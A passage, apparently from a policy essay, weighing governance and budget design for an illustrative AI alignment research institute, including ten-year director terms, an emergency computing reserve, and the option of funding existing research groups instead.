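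A director's ability to choose good questions may stay useful after the original questions are obsolete, which may justify ten-year terms even though they look long by comparison. The year-5 review guards against cases where a director's judgment doesn't stay useful. Much shorter terms would make directors spend their time looking for their next job, possibly at a company whose models they were studying.

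The rules could let the board release half of the reserve in one year in an emergency. Spending 18 million euros on computing would nearly triple that year's computing budget, but the remaining reserve would replace the federal payments for only 15 months. The institute could respond to a change in AI this way only once, and doing so would reduce its protection from a minister.

No clause helps much if the most important decisions about AI are made within the next two or three years. If AI systems learned to do most alignment research themselves, an institute would need far more computing power and fewer staff than this budget provides for. Governments that expect either of these should fund people who are already working. For 36 million euros, the cost of running the illustrative institute for one year, they could give 12 existing groups a million euros a year each for three years. Those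 groups could begin at once, though they would have less protection from their funders.
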